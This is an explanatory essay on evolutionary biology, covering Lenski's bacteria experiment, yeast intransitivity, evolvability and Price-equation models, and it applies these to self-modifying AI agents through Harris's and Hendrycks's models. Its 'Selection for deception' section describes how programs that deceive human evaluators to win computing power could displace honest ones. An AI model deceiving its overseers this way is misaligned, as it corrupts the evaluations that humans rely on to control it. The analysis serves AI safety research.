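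Wright complained that Gould's two books on complexity never mention arms races. Gould did discuss them in his 1994 article, where he accepted that such trends could be predictable locally once they had started. His example was the work of the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who used "escalation" to describe how crabs' claws and the shells of the snails they eat both became stronger over time. Vermeij's evidence includes the spread of thick walls, spines and narrow openings among marine snails as shell-crushing crabs and fish became more common. He and his colleagues also found that healed breaks in fossil shells were more frequent from the late Cretaceous onward than in Carboniferous and Triassic snails. A healed break records a failed attack, so more of them could mean more attacks, stronger shells or both.

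Vermeij's case is probably the strongest in the fossil record for lasting improvement. As in other arms races, the improvement is specific to one kind of danger, so a snail might do better with a thinner shell where there are no crabs. Vermeij also thought that animals adapt mainly to their enemies, so crabs' claws may have evolved as much in response to other crabs as to the snails they eat. That would make escalation more lopsided than the race between Dawkins's foxes and rabbits.

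If lineages get better at surviving over time, older groups should be less likely to go extinct than younger ones. The American biologist Leigh Van Valen tested this in 1973 with fossil data from many groups. As he restated the result in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, the probability of extinction was constant, within the error of the data, for almost every group whose members lived in similar ways. For example, if a group starts with 1,000 genera and loses half of those remaining every ten million years, it has 500 left after ten million years, 250 after twenty and 125 after thirty. A genus that has lasted thirty million years has the same chance of surviving the next ten million as one that has just appeared. Frozen Evolution's *Extinctions, macroevolutionary trends* describes the same pattern for species.

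Van Valen proposed that a species' chance of extinction stays about the same even as it improves, because all its competitors, predators and parasites adapt as fast as it does. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. It generalizes the stalemate between foxes and rabbits.

The finding doesn't prove this. Extinction would also be independent of age if it mostly resulted from changes in climate or sea level that no amount of earlier adaptation could prepare organisms for. Gould's example is the asteroid impact 65 million years ago. Tiny algae called diatoms survived it much better than most other single-celled plankton, possibly because many diatoms could lie dormant. They seem to have evolved dormancy to get through dark polar winters or shortages of the silica they need for their skeletons,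 and it may have happened to work for months of darkness under a dust cloud. Gould did not think this made diatoms superior to the plankton that died.

One long-term change does look like an improvement. *Decline in extinction rates* finds that the rate for marine and other life as a whole has fallen over about the past half billion years, roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. This is compatible with Van Valen's result because he found that rates differ between groups. If the groups that die out quickly gradually disappear, the overall rate falls even though no group gets safer with age. The survivors would be better at lasting, but not necessarily at anything else.

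### Replaying the history of life

Gould asked whether the history of life would come out much the same if we could run it again from the beginning. He was almost certain that humans would not appear a second time. Our ancestors had to be among the few survivors of the early animals, a small group of fish had to evolve fins that could bear weight, an asteroid had to wipe out the dinosaurs, and some African apes had to start walking upright. If any of these events had gone differently, he argued, consciousness like ours might never have evolved.

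Wright thought this confused the chance that humans in particular would evolve with the chance that some intelligent species would, much as a lottery can be certain to have a winner even though any particular ticket is very unlikely to win. He noted that some of the traits that make humans intelligent are also found in other species. Vampire bats give blood to hungry companions who have helped them, and male dolphins form alliances of alliances. Some other species might therefore have eventually evolved the full combination.

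Biologists can replay short stretches of evolution with laboratory populations, but not the four-billion-year history of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently arrive at the same solution, is something similar in nature. The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected hundreds of cases in *Life's Solution* (2003). Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera-like eyes, with a lens that focuses an image onto a light-sensitive layer, though their last common ancestor had no such eye. Bats and toothed whales navigate by echoes. Sabre teeth evolved in cats and in a South American relative of the marsupials. Conway Morris concluded that evolution has a limited number of workable solutions and reaches them repeatedly, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. Gould had drawn the opposite conclusion from the Burgess Shale, a bed of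 Cambrian fossils in Canada that Conway Morris had helped to describe.

A list of convergences is hard to judge as evidence because it leaves out solutions that evolved only once, such as the elephant's trunk and human language. Anole lizards are a better test because we can also count the failures to converge. The American biologist Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied them on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Each island has species with short legs and slender bodies that live on thin twigs, and species with long legs for running and jumping that live low on tree trunks. Other types live in the treetops or in grass and bushes. In 1998, Losos's team used DNA to work out the family tree and found that the twig lizards of one island were generally not the closest relatives of those on another. Much the same set of types had evolved separately on each island, which looks very much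 like a replay of evolution with the same result.

The match isn't perfect. Only the two largest islands have all six of the standard types, and many anoles on the American mainland don't fit any of them. In *Improbable Destinies* (2017), Losos takes a position between Gould and Conway Morris. He thinks convergence is common, especially among close relatives in similar places, but he also describes animals that have no counterpart elsewhere, such as the platypus and the kiwi.

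Similar problems and similar starting materials both matter. The islands have similar trees, so their lizards faced similar problems, such as moving along thin twigs, where long legs make a lizard clumsy. The lizards also started with similar bodies, including sticky toe pads inherited from a common ancestor. Shared materials probably also help to explain the similarity between the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which use related light-sensitive proteins and some of the same genes. The eyes differ where their starting materials differed. In vertebrate eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass out through the retina, while in octopus eyes they run behind those cells.

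None of this puts the results on a single scale. The anoles repeatedly evolved a set of types, each good on its own part of the tree and worse on the others. If they had been evolving toward one standard of "better", each island should have ended up with one kind of lizard.

Like explanations of convergent evolution, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts what agents will do from the problems they share. Convergent evolution makes it more plausible that shared problems can produce shared solutions without copying. It is a weak test of whether this happens across different final goals, because selection applies the same criterion to every lizard, the number of descendants it leaves. The paperclip agent and the proof agent also began as the same program, so some of their early rewrites might match because of that shared origin, just as all anoles have toe pads because they inherited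 them from a common ancestor. Comparing two agents built in quite different ways would be more informative.

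## Evolution in the laboratory

Darwin could not test whether modern animals would outcompete the extinct animals of the Eocene. But bacteria can survive freezing, so biologists who evolve them in the laboratory can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

The American biologist Richard Lenski began the longest experiment of this kind in 1988, with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one strain. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask, where glucose is the only food the ancestor can use. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then stop growing until the next transfer. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, researchers freeze a sample of each population. The food, temperature and routine stay the same, and there are no predators. The populations had gone through 73,500 generations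 when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work, according to *The stagnation paradox*.

To measure fitness, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor and count both types before and after they grow. A harmless genetic marker makes the colonies of one type red and those of the other white. If the evolved cells increase from $E_0$ to $E_1$ and the ancestral cells from $A_0$ to $A_1$, relative fitness is

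$$w = \frac{\ln(E_1/E_0)}{\ln(A_1/A_0)}$$

A fitness of 1 means that evolved and ancestral cells grow equally well. With a fitness of 1.7, a culture that starts the day with equal numbers of each ends it with eight or nine evolved cells for every ancestral one.

### Fitness without a visible ceiling

One might expect a population in an unchanging flask to run out of improvements. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, followed fitness over 50,000 generations. It rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Two simple curves have that shape, and with $t$ as the number of generations the best fits were

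$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

The first curve levels off at about 1.70. The second, a power law, has no upper limit, but each doubling of elapsed time eventually adds only about 7 per cent.

| Generation | Fitness on the curve with a ceiling | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
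| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted the data better and also made better predictions. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later gains roughly correctly, while the curve with a ceiling underestimated them. Even millions of generations ahead, the power law implies growth rates that some bacteria can already reach in ideal conditions.

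*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested the two curves on another 10,000 generations. Because the predicted gains were so small, the team ran more than 1,100 competitions. They used an opponent from generation 40,000 because the original ancestor had fallen too far behind. Wiser and Lenski (2015) explain in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* that the counts become less precise when one competitor is losing badly. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness in the nine populations they could test rose by 5.1 per cent. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9 per cent, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3 per cent.

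*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the older data with a second measure of fitness, the difference between the two logarithms in the formula above instead of their ratio. The power law fitted slightly better than its rival on both measures. On the ratio, it explained 70.1 per cent of the variation, against 68.2. More surprisingly, the two measures often gave different answers about which of the twelve populations was fittest, so even with one environment and one kind of contest, the answer depends partly on the choice of formula. For example, suppose population X grows 150-fold in a day while the ancestor beside it grows 50-fold, and population Y grows 84-fold while its ancestor grows 30-fold. X is fitter on the difference (1.10 to 1.03), but Y is fitter on the ratio (1.30 to 1.28).

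About 25 years of steady improvement at a single, very simple task is strong evidence that a fixed task does not soon run out of room for improvement, although no finite record can prove that fitness will keep rising forever.

The evolved bacteria are better than their ancestor at competing for a shared supply of glucose. In a flask of its own, an evolved population yields fewer, though larger, cells than the ancestor does, so it is worse by the standard of how many bacteria a flask can support. *The stagnation paradox* points out that people often take the fitness figures to mean that the evolved population would do better there.

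### Costs away from home

A population that lives on glucose for decades gains nothing from being able to eat other foods. Biologists have two explanations for why it might lose that ability. Mutations that help it on glucose may harm it on other foods, which would be a true trade-off. Alternatively, mutations that make no difference on glucose may damage the unused abilities, and selection does not remove them.

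In an early study, the bacteria's respiration on many other foods had dropped quickly and in much the same way across populations, which favoured trade-offs as the explanation. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and found a decline even on glucose, the one food on which the bacteria had certainly improved. They therefore measured growth directly and got a different result. The table counts combinations of a bacterial strain and a food. Some populations had lost part of their DNA repair machinery, which raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold, and the last two rows separate them from the rest.

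| Strains | Grew faster than the ancestor | Grew slower |
|---|---|---|
| All, at 20,000 generations | 165 | 99 |
| All, at 50,000 generations | 119 | 167 |
| Normal mutation rate, at 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| High mutation rate, at 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

After 50,000 generations on glucose, bacteria with a normal mutation rate still grew better than the ancestor on most of these foods. This is modest evidence of goal-neutral improvement, made stronger because Leiby and Marx had mostly picked foods on which the earlier study reported losses. Most of the damage was in the populations with a high mutation rate, as expected under the second explanation. Cooling those strains from the usual 37°C to 30°C restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they could no longer grow on a food, probably because many of their proteins had become unstable.

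Selection can produce trade-offs and side effects. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, reviews changes in diet and heat tolerance and concludes that early in the experiment, selection widened the range of conditions in which the bacteria could grow in some respects and narrowed it in others. Several populations also came to grow best on glucose only when the medium contained citrate, which helps them take up iron, according to *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*.

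The paperclip agent that deleted its proof library made a trade-off. The experiments with bacteria suggest that it could also lose its skill at proofs without gaining anything, because it never checked whether its rewrites had damaged a skill it didn't use. How much two agents diverge would then depend on how careful they are as well as on what they want.

### Chance and history

Michael Travisano and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, asked how much a population's past affects its later evolution. They took one bacterium from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each, and grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for another 1,000 generations.

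The design separates the effects of adaptation, chance and history. A change shared by all 36 populations reflects adaptation. Differences among the three populations from one founder come from chance, because they had the same start and the same food. Lasting differences between the twelve groups show the effect of history. The founders varied widely in how well they grew on maltose, but by the end the populations had reached similar fitness, since those that started badly gained most. Cell size, which had little to do with fitness, still depended heavily on history and chance.

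Later work suggests that adaptation erases the effects of history less completely than earlier results implied. Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, found that fitness itself depended on both distant ancestry and recent adaptation to other environments, though only the recent history had predictable effects. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, review many such experiments and report that populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved commonly differ more in other environments.

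If this carries over to AI systems, a developer who selects on performance should expect different lineages to converge in performance but still differ in whatever the tests don't measure, which could include their final goals. Two systems might reach the same score because both adapted to the test, and still have different goals because they started out differently.

Lenski's populations never became fully alike in fitness either. Of the nine that Lenski and colleagues could test, the three with a high mutation rate were the fittest at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Another population, Ara+1, was the least fit every time. It also gained the least over those 20,000 generations, even though helpful mutations usually add more to less fit bacteria. Earlier changes, each apparently helpful enough to spread, seem to have left it with few ways to improve. Lenski and colleagues suspect that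 the cause is mobile DNA that jumps into genes and disrupts them, but they call this conjecture.

The most famous difference between the flasks is that bacteria in one population began to eat citrate after about 15 years. The medium has always contained plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't use it as food when oxygen is present. Descendants of the citrate-eating bacteria came to dominate the flask and then diversified. Blount and colleagues note that no other population had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

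This population might simply have had a very rare mutation. Lenski's team tested this by reviving frozen bacteria from different stages of its history and letting them evolve again. The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* reports that bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never evolved the ability to eat citrate, while some from later generations did. The final step therefore depended on earlier mutations, which had spread long before the ability appeared. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* traces part of this preparation and part of the later refinement to changes in an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that the lineage had to keep its potential to evolve the ability until competition eased.

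The experiment's standard fitness scale can't measure its largest innovation, the ability to eat citrate. Lenski and colleagues also left the citrate eaters out of the fitness comparison, because they have a food that their opponents lack and the result of a contest therefore depends on how many of each there are.

### Winning every step and losing to an ancestor

Lenski and colleagues assumed that fitness is *transitive*, as height is, when they replaced the original ancestor with an opponent from generation 40,000. If B is 3 centimetres taller than A, and C is 2 centimetres taller than B, then C is 5 centimetres taller than A. Hundreds of earlier competitions among 21 samples from one *E. coli* population had shown no significant exceptions to transitivity.

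Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found an exception in one of about 600 yeast populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations. Yeast from generation 335 beat the ancestor by 3.8 per cent, and yeast from generation 1,000 beat the generation 335 yeast by 1.2 per cent. If these advantages added up, the generation 1,000 yeast would have beaten the ancestor by about 5 per cent, but it often lost.

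The cause was a virus that lives inside yeast cells and passes from mother to daughter. It gave the ancestor both a toxin that kills other yeast and immunity to that toxin. By generation 335 the lineage had stopped making the toxin but was still immune. With no toxin left in the flask, immunity was useless, and by generation 1,000 the lineage had lost that too. Meanwhile the yeast's own genes had improved at each stage, so the late yeast was better adapted to the flask than its ancestor, but the ancestor could poison it. When Buskirk and colleagues cured the ancestor of its virus, the late yeast beat it by 4.3 per cent whatever the starting numbers. Against the infected ancestor, the late yeast could win only if it started out common enough, because then there was less toxin in the flask.

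The virus decayed because viruses also competed with each other inside the yeast cells. Those with a broken toxin gene multiplied better there than intact ones, and this made no measurable difference to the yeast as long as no toxin-producing yeast was present. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thesis imagined a similar competition inside a single mind.

Buskirk and colleagues compare the sequence to a Penrose staircase, the optical illusion in which every step goes up and the stairs end where they began. It's not clear how common such sequences are. About half of 142 populations in the same experiment had a weakened toxin or none by the end, and about a tenth had also lost immunity, so the changes involved were common. But the team demonstrated a reversal in only one line of descent. The best-known earlier report is by Paquin and Adams (1983), whose work on evolving yeast is called foundational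 in *Hunger Artists*. Buskirk's team doubts the report, arguing that the experiment was too short for so many types to have replaced one another in turn, so the yeasts it compared were probably rivals living at the same time. Intransitivity is well established among such rivals. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tested strains in groups of three, and the results typically differed from the transitive prediction by around 20 per cent in either direction.

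In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the yeast result, Greig and Ono (2021) write that selection "can sometimes reduce fitness". This is true if fitness is measured against the ancestor, but each new type was fitter than the opponents it actually met.

A Gödel machine whose axioms are true can't end up worse than its ancestor through a series of improvements like this, because it scores every option with the same utility function, and numerical scores can't form a cycle. An agent that keeps whichever draft beats the current version in a direct contest can, and so can a company that replaces its product whenever a new one beats the old. The yeast lineage came to lose to its ancestor without any change of goal, so a system could fail in this way without value drift. The remedy is to keep the old versions and test new ones against them, which is also how the problem was found in the yeast.

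### Selecting for the ability to evolve

If a lineage could get better at improving, as well as better at living in one flask, that would be a stronger candidate for a shared direction. Lenski's experiment gave a hint of this. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* describes a study of competing strains within a single population. The strains that eventually took over had the greatest potential for further adaptation, although early on they were less fit than the rivals they replaced.

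Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, selected for this ability on purpose. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can switch by mutation between two types. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other does neither. Each lineage had to switch back and forth repeatedly, with six days to produce the non-mat type and three to produce the mat type. Each round started from a single colony, so each switch required a new mutation. A lineage that failed went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaced it. There were four groups of eight lineages.

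One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the winning lineages had damaged DNA repair, which raised their mutation rate across the genome at least 300-fold. In the fourth group, after 80 switches, mutations had become concentrated in one gene that controls cellulose, at a spot where a sequence of seven DNA letters could repeat. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so one extra copy of the sequence garbles the rest of the gene and turns it off. Losing that copy, or gaining two more, turns the gene on again. Cells easily miscopy repeats like this, and each added copy makes another error more likely. With six copies, the gene mutated about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere stayed normal. Once lineages began turning the gene on and off in this way, the extinction rate fell from 26 to 10 per cent per switch.

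This mechanism arose through a series of mutations, each of which spread because it produced the type that the current round required, not because of what it would do later. Lineages that had made the same switch by different mutations differed in how easily they could switch back, and the extinctions selected among them. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and think such strict selection on lineages is probably rare in nature. Their main exception is disease-causing bacteria that must keep changing to escape a host's immune system, and these have similar repeats.

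An experiment by Barnett and colleagues bears on whether the gain carried over to new challenges. They took a bacterium with one extra copy of the sequence and made its descendants switch every day, in populations a thirtieth of the size. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these were extinct a day later. The lineages that gained copies survived, and within ten switches some had 16 extra. So the mechanism adapted quickly to a faster version of the same challenge.

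The other, less expected result was that 21 per cent of switches to the non-mat type by way of the repeat came with an additional mutation, against 6 per cent of switches by other routes. Some of these extra mutations were useful in their own right, and two of them together raised the fitness of the mat type by about 40 per cent. The likely reason is that a lineage that switches early has more of the six days left to improve at something else. This is a real spillover, but Barnett and colleagues observed it in the same vessels and the same two ways of life. They did not test the bacteria in an unfamiliar environment, and a repeat in a cellulose gene seems unlikely to help much against, say, a new antibiotic.

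Simulations give similar results. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, used computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Programs that had evolved a useful bias in the effects of their mutations adapted faster to environments their ancestors had met before. In entirely new environments, a higher mutation rate helped instead. A changing environment does not reliably make lineages more evolvable, however. *The variability of evolvability* found that the effect differed between simulated problems under the same selection.

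Proteins provide a more encouraging case. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment that selected a fluorescent protein strongly for yellow, then for another colour. The strongly selected versions folded more reliably, so they tolerated mutations better and reached the new colour sooner. Reliable folding is useful for almost anything a protein might do, just as reliable memory is useful to both the paperclip agent and the proof agent. A high mutation rate is just as widely useful, but it damages traits that selection isn't currently maintaining. In Lenski's flasks, the populations with the highest mutation rates became the fittest on glucose and lost the most fitness on other foods.

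## Mathematical models of selection

Fitness rose in Lenski's flasks for 60,000 generations, but no experiment can show that it had to rise. In 1930 the British statistician Ronald Fisher proved that selection never lowers average fitness if each type has a fixed fitness and offspring are exactly like their parents. The second condition excludes mutation and would also exclude self-modification, so the proof does not establish a general law of improvement.

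### The Price equation

Fisher's result is easiest to derive from an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. Harris (2026) gives the derivation in a few lines in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

Suppose a population contains several types. Type $n$ makes up a share $x_n$ of the population, and each of its members leaves $f_n$ offspring, which is its fitness. Let $z_n$ be any number that describes the type, such as its size, and let $z'_n$ be the average of that number among its offspring. With bars for averages over the population, the average changes in one generation by

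$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, z)}{\bar f} \;+\; \sum_n \frac{f_n x_n}{\bar f}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, so it represents the effect of selection. The sum represents the effect of transmission, which is the average difference between offspring and their parents, counting each parent once for every offspring.

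Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that nothing in the equation refers to genes or biology. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for programs as well as for bacteria. Let $z_n$ be 1 for a program whose final goal is paperclips and 0 for any other program. Then $\bar z$ is the share of programs with that goal, and it can change only through selection or imperfect transmission. Selection occurs when companies copy those programs more or less often than others, as the company did when it renewed its most popular agents every month. Transmission is imperfect when programs design successors whose goals differ from their own, or when a copying error changes a goal, as when staples were added to the paperclip agent's goal. If an engineer made every program copy its goal perfectly, the staples error would not occur, but the company's renewals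 could still change which goals were common.

### Fisher's theorem

To get Fisher's result, let the trait $z$ be fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, and if offspring are exactly like their parents the effect of transmission is zero. That leaves

$$\Delta \bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f} \;\ge\; 0$$

because a variance can't be negative.

Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average should rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, to 1.67. Counting offspring gives the same answer. Fifty individuals with fitness 1 leave 50 offspring and fifty with fitness 2 leave 100, so two-thirds of the next generation has fitness 2.

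Now suppose half of the fitter type's offspring revert to fitness 1. The next generation has 100 individuals with fitness 1 and 50 with fitness 2, and the average falls to 1.33. Selection still adds 0.17, but transmission subtracts 0.33.

Even where Fisher's theorem applies, the improvement it describes is limited by the variation already in the population. Without mutation, the average in the example rises from 1.67 to 1.8 and then 1.89, approaching 2 as the variance runs out. It can never pass 2, because no member of the original population was fitter than that. Further improvement requires new types, which come from mutation, and the theorem excludes mutation. Lenski founded each of his populations from a single strain, so without mutation there would have been almost no variance and almost no improvement.

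A self-modifying agent is an even worse fit. The paperclip agent that rewrites itself a hundred times is a population of one, so unless we count its rejected drafts as members, the variance is always zero and all of its change occurs in transmission. Fisher's theorem has no bearing on whether those rewrites are any good.

### When fitness depends on rivals

Fisher's theorem also requires each type's fitness to stay the same while the population changes. Fitness often changes too, and then average fitness can fall even if every offspring is a perfect copy.

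The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Individuals meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. Let the payoff be the number of offspring, and let $p$ be the share of defectors. A cooperator can then expect $3(1-p)$ and a defector $5-4p$. The defector is ahead by $2-p$, which is positive whatever the share, so defectors spread. The average payoff is

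$$\bar f = 3 - p - p^2$$

which falls all the way from 3, when everyone cooperates, to 1, when everyone defects.

The Price equation shows where the loss comes from. When half the population defects, the average payoff is 2.25. The variance in payoff divided by this average is 0.25, so the average would rise to 2.5 if each type's payoff stayed fixed. But two-thirds of the next generation defects, which lowers the average payoff of both types. The population's average therefore drops to 1.89, which is 0.61 lower than it would have been with fixed payoffs.

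Hendrycks makes the same argument in words and credits it to the biologist John Maynard Smith. A population of altruists does not last, because any selfish individuals that appear do better than the altruists around them. These defectors would beat their cooperative ancestors in any direct contest, unlike the yeast that came to lose to its own ancestor. Selection has improved each individual's result against its neighbours while making everybody worse off, so competition among AI agents may not benefit even the agents.

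### Survival of the flattest

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape, in which each point is a possible genotype (an organism's full set of genes) and the height of the ground is that genotype's fitness. With enough mutation, a population may end up on a lower but broader hill instead of the highest peak. This can happen when the highest peak is narrow, because the offspring of a parent there mostly land on the slopes, while offspring on the broader hill are nearly as fit as their parents. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

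Harris works out a case in which both the peak and the spread of mutations follow a bell curve. A population centred on the peak grows each generation by the factor

$$\lambda = \frac{f_{\max}}{\left(1+\tfrac{\nu}{2}+\sqrt{\nu+\tfrac{\nu^2}{4}}\right)^{d/2}}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the height of the peak, $d$ is the number of traits that can mutate, and $\nu$ is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. For example, compare a peak of height 3 that is only as wide as a typical mutation with a peak of height 2 that is ten times as wide.

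| Traits that can mutate | Growth on the tall, narrow peak | Growth on the low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.21 |

The population on the lower peak wins easily, and with ten traits a population on the higher peak dies out. Without mutation, $\nu$ would be zero and the population on the higher peak would win. Harris cites a 2007 experiment on RNA viruses as confirmation.

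So selection can favour tolerance of copying errors over performance. Like the reliable folding that helped proteins evolve new colours, this tolerance could be useful to agents with very different goals, as long as they make mistakes when they rewrite themselves. A Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile, would benefit much less from it.

### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

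Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, expects self-designed programs to differ in all three respects. A program might design a successor with almost nothing in common with it, and later successors are very unlikely to recreate the original by chance. He therefore replaces the landscape with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. No path returns to an earlier program.

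Two things determine what happens on the tree. One is the probability $Q_{nm}$ that program $m$ designs program $n$, which depends on $m$'s own code and which humans do not control. The other is fitness, $f_m$, the amount of computing power that humans give to $m$'s successors. They might decide this by how well $m$ does some assigned task, or by talking to it and judging for themselves. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ running at time $t$, then

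$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

Harris uses a single example to prove that fitness need not rise. Suppose each program can design only one successor, so the tree is a single line. The fitnesses along it can be any numbers, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on towards zero. Humans can cut the computing power of a worse program, but they have no better program to give it to. Harris suggests that a capable program might design a worse successor because a temporary loss could be a step towards something better. A program could also misjudge its own design.

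What decides success in the long run is a quantity that Harris calls the *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of program $n$ and let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of its descendants after $s$ generations. The exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

or the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the very long run. (The limit doesn't always exist, for instance if growth alternates between high and low for longer and longer periods, and Harris uses upper and lower versions for those cases.) Suppose design A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while design B and all its descendants have fitness 2.

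| Generation | Descendants of A | Descendants of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 |

A is ahead for one generation, but B has overtaken it by the second. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2. A company that compared the two designs only on their immediate results would have wrongly picked A.

Harris proves that a program's exponent can equal or fall below its ancestor's, but never exceed it. The ancestor's descendants include all of the later program's descendants, so the ancestor's lineage must grow at least as fast in the long run. This is consistent with the experiments in which bacteria became better at evolving, because the first bacterium's exponent would already reflect whatever its descendants could become.

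In one of his examples, each program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit, and the steps halve in size every generation. The first program has fitness 1 and an exponent of 2. If its successor is the less fit one, that successor's exponent is only 1. Its lineage then shrinks to a negligible share even if every later step is an improvement, so only the line that improves at every step lasts.

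### When fitness does reach its maximum

Fitness does rise to its highest reachable value under a condition that Harris calls *η-locking*, provided there is an upper limit to the fitness that programs on the tree can reach. The condition is that every program has at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces copies of itself.

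To illustrate the proof, suppose $\eta$ is one-tenth and the highest reachable fitness is 10. Call the locked programs with fitness above 9.5 the top group. Some line within this group grows by a factor of more than 9.5 every generation, and everything outside the group grows more slowly. Programs with fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5. Unlocked programs with higher fitness multiply by at most 10, but a tenth of their successors are locked copies that join the top group, which leaves a factor of at most 9. The top group therefore comes to make up nearly all of the population. The same argument works for any threshold between 9 and 10, so average fitness must approach 10.

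Under a weaker condition, where each program has only a one-in-ten chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, long-run growth can't fall below a tenth of the maximum, but average fitness may go up and down forever. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with zero fitness can repeatedly make up most of the population, even with locking.

As average fitness approaches the maximum, locked copies come to make up nearly the whole population, so almost no program is still redesigning itself. Self-modification finds the good designs, but the theorem depends on a growing number of copies that no longer change. The maximum is only the highest fitness reachable from the first program, so a different first program could have a different maximum, even if humans allocated computing power by the same rule.

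High fitness may not be good for humans either. Harris shows that if a program's average usefulness varies smoothly with its fitness, expected usefulness settles at the level associated with the highest fitness, which could be low. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, the expected result could be disastrous even when nearly every program has maximum fitness.

### Selection for deception

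Harris also considers what happens when deceiving the human evaluators gives a program more computing power. He assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real ability and one from deception, and that programs pass on the two independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, he proves that both contributions rise to their maximum, since total fitness can be at its highest only when both are.

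Suppose that a program can earn up to 6 units of computing power through ability and up to 2 more through deception. The best honest program has fitness 6 and the best deceptive one has fitness 8. If they start out equally common, the honest program's share falls to about 5 per cent in ten generations. This can happen even if nobody wants a deceptive program and the honest program is just as able.

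The result depends on deception taking no computing time away from a program's work. If it did, the fittest program might flatter its evaluators only a little. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people.

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Programs can't communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs to what other programs or humans are doing, and lineages can't merge or borrow each other's code. Each program's fitness is also fixed, whatever else is running. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where average fitness falls because the population has changed, and reversals like the one in yeast.

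### Does the reasoning apply to AI?

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection will probably make the most influential AIs selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. His argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies run many different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy the successful ones.

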